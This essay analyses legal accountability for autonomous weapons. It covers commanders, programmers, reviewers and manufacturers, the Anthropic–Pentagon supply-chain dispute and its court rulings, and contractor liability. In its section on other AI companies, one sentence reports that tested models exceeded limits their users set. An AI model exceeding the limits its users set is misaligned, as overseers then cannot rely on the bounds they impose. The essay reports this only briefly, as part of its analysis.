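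The first of these reasons is decisive on its own, and nearly all scholars accept it. Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's series on autonomous weapons, nevertheless proposes using command responsibility, without a new treaty, to hold commanders responsible for deploying weapons with serious and foreseeable defects. Mako also writes in the same article that the doctrine "fails" when lawyers apply it to these weapons. The proposal is a sensible reform, but under current law a commander's guilt depends on a subordinate's crime, which is missing here.

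Some lawyers would instead extend the idea of effective control to the weapon. Bo and colleagues describe one version, in which a commander keeps control by constantly monitoring the weapon and being able to correct or abort its mission. Perversely, a commander who chose a drone with no antenna might then escape liability, while one who chose a drone with an abort link would have effective control and could be liable.

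Command responsibility does apply when the subordinate is a person. If an operator deliberately directs a munition at civilians, a commander who should have known and did nothing can be guilty. But carelessness is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, so if the operator was only careless, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, and the commander can't be convicted on this basis even under the lower standard of fault for commanders.

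### A commander who aims at civilians

Suppose a Russian commander sent the Molniya drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, knowing that the station served no military purpose. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects, whether or not the attack succeeds. The prosecutor would not have to show that the commander meant to kill the three people beside the apartment building. It would not matter that software chose the exact aim point, because the commander had chosen the station.

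The operator who launched the drone could be guilty too. Under the Rome Statute, obeying an order is a defence only if the person had a legal duty to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not obviously unlawful. A superior could be liable for failing to stop the crews. Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since that morning, which would make it harder for a superior to claim not to have known.

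The case would be even simpler if someone had loaded a target profile for school buses. Heller (2023), in an article defending autonomous weapons, doubts that anyone could deliberately order such a crime without leaving a trace of the order or the programming in the machine. That is plausible as long as investigators can obtain the machine or its records.

### A commander who ignores known false matches

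Suppose a type of munition has twice struck delivery vans in a town. The commander has received the reports but launches five more over the same streets, and one kills the driver of another van. A court could convict the commander if recklessness is enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held. Heller agrees that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance.

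Two mistakes would probably not be enough for the ICC, because they show a risk, not a practical certainty. If the munition had struck a van on each of its last ten flights over the town, the commander would know what to expect "in the ordinary course of events", and that might meet even the stricter standard. The law sets no number of mistakes at which awareness of a risk becomes knowledge.

Human Rights Watch asks whether a mistake by one weapon should count as a warning about others of the same model. For software it usually should, because drones running the same version are prone to the same mistakes. While one soldier's crime is weak evidence about the next soldier, a commander who has seen one drone mistakenly attack a van has good reason to worry about the rest.

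The commander's guilt is less clear if the launch was reasonable and the warning came during the flight. If a working abort link shows the munition turning towards a van and the commander does nothing, that is morally as bad as launching it at the van. But *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) lists failing to suspend an attack among the open questions. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, although some national laws punish them.

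### A commander who trusts a flawed approval

A commander may have a signed legal review and a manual that permits the munition in towns. The tests behind the review used desert scenery, and nobody noticed. The commander follows the manual exactly, and the munition destroys an ambulance.

No court should convict this commander, because an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness. Bo and colleagues add that users may assume the people before them tested and assessed the weapon in good faith, because nobody in a large army can check everything personally. But if the manual had forbidden use in towns, launching there anyway would be evidence that the commander knew of the danger.

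The reviewers are the more natural people to blame. If they approved the munition knowing that the tests were worthless, a prosecutor might charge them with assisting a crime, although it would be hard to say whose. If they were merely careless, they have probably committed no international crime. Some lawyers suggest that the duty to review weapons binds individual reviewers as well as the state, so that a serious failure could make them criminally responsible, but no court has adopted that view.

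In this case, an ambulance crew has died because identifiable people did their jobs badly, yet none of them can be punished under international criminal law. They may still face discipline, and some countries have laws on negligent killing that could apply in war. But negligence is hard to prove when the weapon's design encourages its users to trust it too much.

### A programmer who wrote the target list before the war

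Programmers make some of the most important targeting decisions, often years before a launch. For example, an engineer might add petrol stations to a drone's target classes in peacetime, and an army might use the drone to attack petrol stations three years later.

A war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be connected with it, and the engineer did the work before any conflict began. The engineer could still be liable, because the law on aiding and abetting covers help given far from the crime and well before it. But Bo and colleagues report that a prosecutor would generally have to show that the engineer knew of the conflict in which the army was using the weapon, knew that the work would assist a crime, and contributed substantially to it. The Rome Statute also requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who wrote a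 general-purpose list and never learned how the army used it would almost certainly go free.

The engineer's legal position changes if they keep updating the software during the war. After the first reports of burning petrol stations, each time the engineer leaves the class in a new version, they know what it is for. The prosecutor might still struggle to prove purpose at the ICC, but could make a reasonable case before a court that requires only knowledge.

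Heller argues that involving more people, such as programmers, can make it easier to hold someone responsible. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the problem, but the programmer did, so Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But aiding and abetting normally requires somebody else to have committed the crime, and the officer has not. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, which the Rome Statute allows even if the officer is innocent. The prosecutor would then have to show that the programmer meant the weapon to attack policemen or was practically certain that it would, not just that the programmer knew the software had a weakness.

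There may also be no single programmer. Different teams, sometimes in different companies, label the training pictures, train the software and set its thresholds, and the army may change the settings later.

### Heller and Bo on human error

Heller, who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that nobody can be punished for an autonomous weapon's error that no human foresaw. The same is true of soldiers' honest mistakes. A soldier who fires at an ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, is not guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Nor is a bombardier when an unexpected wind carries the bombs into a neighbourhood. Heller concludes that unpunishable errors count against autonomous weapons only if the weapons make them more often than human soldiers do.

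This test can conflict with the aim of harming fewer people. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, human soldiers wrongly strike civilians ten times, four times through crimes and six times by honest mistake. Machines in their place do so eight times, and nobody is at fault for any of those strikes. Wrongful strikes have fallen by two, but the number for which nobody can be held responsible has risen from six to eight. Heller's test would therefore give the accountability objection some force. He would presumably still prefer the machines, because he judges weapons by the harm they do, but someone who thinks victims are owed a trial might disagree.

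Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replied in 2025 that the comparison is misconceived because armies are combining people and software rather than replacing people with software. People label the data and choose the target profiles, software proposes targets, and other people approve them, so an error usually has several linked causes. Bo cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. It would be hard to say whether a wrong strike under those conditions was a human or a machine error.

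Bo also argues that the existing gap is avoidable. Courts could place more weight on failures to supervise and on foreseeable risks. She worries that courts will blame whoever was nearest. In some aviation accidents, the pilot took the blame even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that whether machines follow the law better than people is an empirical question, with a separate answer for each kind of combat. In the air and at sea, machines may soon follow it better. In dense cities, this might take decades or never happen. He accepted that researchers need to study how people and machines work together, but pointed out that some armies use these weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He also said that the burden of proof always lies with the state that wants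 to use the weapon.

Bo is right that errors often cannot be divided between people and machines, but an army could still make the comparison by measuring the civilian harm done by whole units with and without the weapon. Her more damaging objection is that there are few statistics on how often human soldiers make targeting errors. Heller replies that psychologists have studied human judgement under stress, and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence shows how often soldiers mistakenly attack civilians in a particular kind of battle. If the state has to prove that its weapon does at least as well as its soldiers, and nobody knows how well the soldiers do, few states could yet meet Heller's own standard for using one among civilians.

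### Whether there is a gap at all

Some writers think the search for a culprit is mistaken. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog argues that criminal liability is about individual guilt. If an officer sends out a generally reliable soldier who then decides to shoot a civilian, few people would call the officer a murderer. The post asks why the officer should be guiltier for sending a machine that may fail less often, just because nobody can punish the machine. Vincent Müller, who co-wrote the proposal for a tolerated level of error, likewise argues in a passage Heller quotes that rare killings for which nobody is responsible do not compel a ban. He calls a principle that allows no such killings "untenable in practice".

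A stronger version of this argument denies that the gap exists. Either someone was at fault in building, approving or launching the weapon and is to blame, or no one was at fault and the death was an accident for which no one deserves punishment. Either way, no one escapes a deserved punishment because a machine was involved.

This is persuasive about blame, but criminal law covers much less. The sloppy reviewers deserve some blame for the ambulance crew's deaths, and so does a commander who never asked how the munition behaves in towns, but international law has no crime to charge them with. That gap comes from how states wrote the treaties, and it would also exist for a carelessly approved artillery shell. Autonomous weapons make it more important because they move so much of the decision to people far from the battlefield, who are more likely to be careless than murderous.

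States could therefore narrow the gap without banning the weapons. Some already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. The 2022 SIPRI study found that existing law clearly covers people who deliberately use these weapons to attack civilians, but that the law on reckless users is unsettled. It urged governments to specify what each person involved, from developer to commander, has to know and do. A court could then judge the reviewers' conduct against a written duty.

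### Evidence, politics and the reach of the court

Even a clear crime may never lead to a trial. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare with any weapon, partly because governments are reluctant to prosecute their own forces for unintended harm.

One obstacle is evidence, because an attack drone usually destroys itself. Even the computers recovered in Ukraine, which contained the drones' target classes, held no record of who approved those classes, what the commander had read or what the launch crew believed about the petrol station. Any such records are in Russia. Human Rights Watch notes that command responsibility cases typically depend on internal military evidence and the cooperation of the state that holds it.

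Digital logs could make some cases easier to investigate than those involving a rifle, because a weapon can record its software version, its settings and when it was activated. Neural networks make investigation harder, since engineers may be unable to explain why the software mistook a van for a tank. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states prohibit designs that make it impossible to trace an incident to its cause. That would help only if the army also kept the logs and gave them to investigators. States have wide discretion over how they investigate their own forces, and they rarely publish the details.

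The ICC can step in when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. But without a referral from the UN Security Council, it generally needs the crime to have happened on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, or the suspect to be a national of one. Russia, the United States, China and Israel are not members. Ukraine is, so the court can investigate Russian attacks there. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, alleging both attacks on civilian objects and clearly excessive harm to civilians. The warrants show that people far above the launch crew can be charged with these crimes. But Russia does not hand over its nationals, and the court cannot hold a trial without the accused.

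When Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court, it declared that for seven years from January 2025 it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals. If the declaration holds, a Ukrainian commander who used a Hornet recklessly could be prosecuted only in national courts, either in Ukraine or, for grave breaches, in any other country that arrested the commander.

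### Punishment and the credibility of a promise

The threat of punishment makes some promises more believable than others. Commanders can control whether they keep a promise not to aim a weapon at civilians. Breaking that promise is a crime under every version of the law, and it may leave a record. An outsider therefore has some reason to believe a commander's promise if the commander's own country prosecutes its soldiers, or if the commander might one day travel to a country that would prosecute them.

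The threat of punishment does much less to make credible a promise that the weapon will not mistake a van for a tank. No commander would go to prison for an honest error, so the threat adds no assurance beyond what the test results already provide.

The law can even discourage people from finding out how a weapon behaves. If a commander checks a munition's record of false matches, sees that it is bad and launches anyway, a court that accepts recklessness could convict. A commander who never checks is at worst negligent, which is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians under either treaty. Some national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor then has to prove that it was deliberate.

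An army could remove this advantage by sending every commander the record with each new software version and logging that they received it. It could also require a named officer to certify that the record is complete, and national law could make a false certificate a crime. The officer would be promising only that the army has disclosed the errors it knows about, not that the weapon never errs. An officer can keep that promise, and a court can check whether they did. Much of the record would have to come from the manufacturer, whose engineers may know about false matches that nobody in the army has seen.

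## What manufacturers can promise and what they can be held to

The company that makes a munition often knows more about how it fails than the army that launches it. Its engineers chose the software's training pictures, set the threshold for a match and watched early versions fail. They may know that nearly all their pictures of lorries come from two countries, or that the software does badly at dusk. But they rarely know where the army will send the munition, which civilian vehicles use the roads there or how the enemy will camouflage its tanks. The army may also retrain the software or add a new type of target after delivery.

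A manufacturer can promise only how an unaltered copy of its munition will behave under stated conditions. If it advertises that the munition "complies with IHL", it is promising something about decisions that others will make.

### Whole weapons, AI models and parts

The maker of a whole weapon can test the camera, software, navigation and fuse together, and can build in limits such as a timer or a geographic boundary. The drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia apparently failed in flight. A company that had the whole aircraft could have looked for that fault, but a supplier of only the recognition software could not.

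Suppliers of AI models are further from the strike. The same general-purpose model can summarise intelligence and help plan an attack, and its supplier may not know what a contractor has connected it to. André Oboler, who teaches law at La Trobe University in Melbourne, says in AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* that private technology firms tend to release a product, see whether it makes money and "alter things on the fly". That practice can work for a photo app, because users report the faults and the faults are rarely fatal, but it suits weapons badly.

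Suppliers of general-purpose parts know least about the weapon. Nvidia designed the Jetson Orin for robots and other small machines, and the cheapest version costs $249. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, according to Tom's Hardware. They found it in the V2U drone, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The United States controls exports of the large AI chips used in data centres, but not exports of these modules.

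Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups, that many resellers offer used ones, and that it cannot track them after sale. It promised "appropriate action" if it finds a customer violating export controls. That promise doesn't cover a Russian factory that buys used modules through a reseller, because the factory isn't Nvidia's customer.

Nvidia could in principle make every module check in over the internet and disable those that turn up in the wrong place. But many honest users run their machines offline, and a determined army would probably find a way round the check. Tracing the serial numbers of recovered modules to their first buyers and cutting off the resellers involved would be more practical. This might delay the next thousand drones, but it would not affect what they attack, because Nvidia did not choose their target classes.

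### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to hold the Pentagon to limits on autonomous weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

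That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the limits reflected what the company knew about its models, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On surveillance, the company argued partly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

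A manufacturer is well qualified to make the argument about reliability. A lawyer reviewing a weapon built around Claude would want to know that Anthropic thought Claude unfit for that use. The argument about surveillance law is more political, and Anthropic has no special authority on what the law ought to say.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court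 later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

The Pentagon also had a serious worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could not plan a battle that depended on such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 26 February, the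 day he refused Hegseth's terms, he said publicly that the company had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts.

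| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September 2026) |

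Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

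The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader law and reached the opposite result. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes their explanation that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions, which the Pentagon would need because it could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber".

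Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, and she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar criticism and calls the law as now interpreted a potentially coercive tool.

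The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, although the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech. In an extract that appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, which is good evidence for its view. The evidence on the other side is that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "ideology", and that Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the formal decision that they were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if the Pentagon considered the company a threat to national security.

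Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

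### Limits the customer does not want

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had broken it, the company would probably not have found out. If it had, it could have sued or withheld the next model, but the current one would have kept working.

A remote off-switch would have made the promise enforceable, but it would also have given the Pentagon a much better reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because an enemy might steal the codes or the company might use the switch during a battle. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk even without such a switch. A supplier may therefore lose the customer if it can restrict its product after delivery, but without that ability it has only a contract to rely on.

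The appeals ruling may make even ordinary features risky for suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could "deny" the government its product. On the same reading, a drone maker might also be able to "deny" its product if it locked a geographic fence into the software against the Pentagon's wishes, though there would be no dispute if the Pentagon had ordered the fence. Manufacturers can build in any limit their customer wants, but they can guarantee stricter limits than the customer's own policy only if the customer agrees.

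Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected governments also answer to voters for how they fight, while company executives do not. This is a strong objection to a company approving or vetoing individual missions, but a weaker one to a fixed limit that both sides know before they sign, because the military can plan around it or buy elsewhere.

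The judges' doubts about Claude also support Anthropic's position on weapons. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If those traits make a model too risky for the Pentagon's computers, they are an even stronger reason not to let one choose whom to kill. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not help, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others.

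A manufacturer could limit the weapon's search area so that it can be widened only with a code from the army's own legal adviser, and keep no code for itself. A commander could not then widen the area alone, and the company could not interfere with a mission. Protection for civilians would still depend on how well the legal adviser did the job, but the weapon would at least enforce a limit that otherwise exists only on paper.

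### What other AI companies accepted

Other companies were more accommodating. Press reports in February said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

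That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Unless the contract fixes the policy as of signing, OpenAI has mostly obtained a promise that the Pentagon will follow its own rules. Anthropic's ban would have applied even if those rules changed.

OpenAI also said that it would run the models on cloud servers, behind its own safety software, and would not install them on weapons. This is a real technical limit, because a drone without a radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His opinion should be discounted somewhat because he was writing about a rival that was taking over his company's business, though it may indeed be hard for software to screen requests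 by their purpose. But a company that runs its model in the cloud and operates the safety software has more control over the model in use than Anthropic had over Claude. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which suggests that technical control was not its main concern.

None of these contracts guarantees that a model will stay within the limits its users set. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had exceeded such limits during tests.

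### Suing the manufacturer

If a manufacturer's promise turns out to be false, the people harmed might sue. For American weapons, their chances depend largely on a case about a helicopter. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so that nobody could push it open against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a military manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

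1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Suppose the Pentagon orders a munition that mistakes no more than one lorry in a thousand for a tank. If the munition meets this limit but still destroys a civilian lorry, the contractor defence probably protects its maker. If it mistakes ten in a thousand, it does not conform to the specification and the defence fails. If the Pentagon asked only for failures at "acceptable levels", the phrase in its directive, the specification is arguably too vague for the maker to rely on. A precise limit therefore gives the army something to test and shows the maker what it must achieve to be safe from lawsuits.

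The third condition rewards manufacturers for disclosing false matches they have discovered. But it covers only dangers they know about, so a company that runs fewer tests has less to disclose, much as a commander who never asks about false matches is safer from prosecution.

Manufacturers long had even broader protection in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. American law allows people to sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied this exclusion to the undeclared fighting in the Gulf. It also protected the manufacturers, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people the armed forces fire at, even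 if the crew fires at the wrong aircraft.

The Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Hencely v. Fluor* on 22 April 2026. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to stop him. The Army's investigation found that Fluor, which ran operations at the base, had failed to supervise the man properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026). He had built the bomb with tools he did not need for his job. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone.

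The Supreme Court let Hencely's lawsuit against Fluor proceed by six votes to three. The ruling protects a contractor if the lawsuit challenges a government decision that the contractor "merely carried out", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense*, but Hencely alleged that Fluor had departed from its instructions. The Court also held that the exclusion for combatant activities protects the government and not private contractors, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Government-Contractor Defense*. Three justices dissented because they feared that juries would second-guess military decisions. Their fear had some basis, since the Army had approved the bomber's employment despite knowing of his links to the Taliban. Fluor can still argue that it was following the Army's wishes.

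*Hencely* undermines the part of *Koohi* that extended the government's protection to manufacturers. The families of the airliner's passengers might still have lost, because the Navy had approved the design of Aegis and the system had correctly recorded the airliner's climb. A family whose car was hit by an autonomous munition could have a better case if the contract required the munition to stay within a set area and a software fault sent it outside. The maker would then have broken its instructions, much as Fluor did.

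Such a family would still face obstacles that Hencely did not. He was an American soldier, and an Army report had found the company at fault. Foreign civilians would need the specification, the software version and the flight data. Most of this would be secret, and the government could ask a judge to keep that evidence out of court. They would also have to show that the fault lay in the product, not in how the crew had set the fence.

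### The military exclusion in European law

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the safety of AI products. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. But Article 2 excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier of recruitment software will therefore have safety duties under the Act that a supplier of military targeting software will not.

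The EU AI Act exempts military systems because, according to its preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states and public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption makes some sense, since rules written for banks and employers would fit a battlefield badly and member states would not have agreed to let the EU regulate their weapons. But international humanitarian law does not require a software company to test its product or keep records, so the company has those duties only if a contract or national law imposes them.

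The exclusion is narrower for products with both civilian and military uses. If a company sells the same drone software to farmers and armies, the Act still covers the civilian version. An army's reviewers could learn something from that version's documentation about how the software recognises vehicles, although nobody will have tested it on camouflaged tanks.

### Warranties, insurance and strict liability

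A buyer could use a contract to impose duties on the manufacturer that the law does not. In a warranty, the manufacturer promises that the weapon has certain properties and pays if it does not. A warranty makes most sense for properties that the manufacturer controls and the army can check, such as a geofence that keeps the weapon inside its permitted area, a timer that stops the munition, a fuse that deactivates itself and software that matches the tested version. A warranty against the weapon mistaking something else for a target is harder to write. The manufacturer would blame unfamiliar scenery or a change by the army, and the strike might have destroyed the evidence.

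The American record with weapons warranties is discouraging. Congress made them compulsory for major weapons in the 1980s and abolished the requirement in 1997, after government auditors found that the Pentagon was recovering only a small part of what it paid for them. Those warranties covered general workmanship and performance, and manufacturers added the expected cost to the price. A warranty on a few safety limits might do better, because its main use would be to make the manufacturer state the limits and show that it has tested them.

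Insurance could give manufacturers a financial reason to test their weapons, even if they feel no moral duty to do so and buyers don't ask about testing. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 single-use drones and must pay $1 million each time one strikes outside its permitted area. After 300 trials without a failure, its insurer can be confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A cautious insurer would prepare for up to 100 failures, or $100 million, and charge around $10,000 per drone. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.1% and the charge to around $1,000 per drone. The extra 2,700 trials would save the manufacturer $90 million in insurance, so they would be worth running if they cost less than about $33,000 each.

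Insurers have good reasons to avoid covering autonomous weapons. Ordinary policies exclude war, partly because it causes many losses at once. A new jammer could cause hundreds of drones running the same software to cross their geofences within a week. The insurer would have to cap what it pays, and the manufacturer or the government would bear any loss above the cap.

Strict liability would make the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective weapon even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove what the manufacturer's engineers knew or should have known, and the company could not gain by avoiding tests. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, works broadly like this and treats software as a product, but nobody has yet tried it on a weapon.

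If manufacturers were strictly liable for every unlawful strike, they would pay for commanders' decisions as well as their own mistakes. They would then want to approve where the army uses their drones, see its flight data and disable any drones it misuses. These demands are reasonable from a company that pays for accidents, but they would give it the kind of control over operations that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for faults that arise before delivery, such as a broken timer or an undisclosed false match, than for the choice of target area.

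### The objection from defence supply

The usual argument against all these schemes is that armies would get fewer weapons and pay more for them. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Boyle*, predicting that contractors would either refuse to build what the government ordered or raise their prices, so that taxpayers would pay the damages. An army under attack may reasonably prefer a thousand imperfect drones this month to a hundred insured ones next year. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than the small workshops that build many of Ukraine's drones, and a bankrupt workshop would be unable to compensate victims.

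There is a strong argument against unlimited liability, but liability is partly meant to raise prices. If the safer of two drones costs less to insure, the army has a reason to choose it. The government can also take over the largest risks, as American law already allows for contractors doing unusually hazardous work. It should leave the manufacturer some of the loss, because a fully protected company gains nothing from better tests. A cap of, say, $5 million per contract would be enough to make managers take the risk seriously without putting the firm out of business.

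A warranty is also weak because normally only the buyer can enforce it. An army has little reason to sue its own supplier over a bus hit in another country, especially during a war in which it needs the next delivery. The contract could let injured civilians claim directly, but they would need to know which software version the weapon was running and where the crew had set its geographic boundary. Only the army and the manufacturer are likely to have those records.

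## Whether outsiders can check that the limits are kept

Courts, journalists and enemy governments usually have only what is left at the scene of an attack. To check a promise about a weapon, they also need the army's and the manufacturer's records.

### Evidence at the scene

Outside investigators can learn the most from wreckage when the drone did not explode. They can see whether it had an antenna and trace its parts by serial number. If the memory is not encrypted, they can also read the software, as Ukrainian investigators did with drones recovered around Zaporizhzhia. Investigators could then repeat some of the maker's tests with pictures the maker did not choose. For example, they could run their own photographs of local buses and ambulances through the software and count how often it mistakes them for targets.

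Outsiders may not always be able to examine the software in recovered drones. Encrypting a drone's memory is cheap, and an army has good reason to do it once it learns from press reports that the enemy has accessed its software. The side under attack also usually collects the wreckage, so everyone else has to trust that it hasn't added or removed anything.

Video can fill some of these gaps when a drone has a pilot. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had committed murder as a crime against humanity by hunting civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region. Its evidence included drone footage from Russian social media channels that showed what the pilots could see as they attacked. If an autonomous drone sends no video, there is no footage to post, and investigators may have less evidence of an equally unlawful strike.

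Most of the information outsiders lack is in the army's own files. A launch log could record the software version, the target profile, the permitted area, the time limit and the name of the person who activated the weapon. This log stays on the ground, so it survives the explosion. A flight log, including the image that triggered the strike, is harder to keep because a single-use drone without a radio link destroys its memory when it hits the target. An armoured recorder like an airliner's could preserve this record, but it might cost more than the drone.

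### The school in Minab

International law leaves most investigation of a strike to the state that carried it out. States must investigate possible war crimes by their own forces, and Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to report violations. The Protocol also created an outside investigator, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it can act only if the states involved have accepted its authority. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The commission offered to investigate the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, but the American and Afghan governments never agreed.

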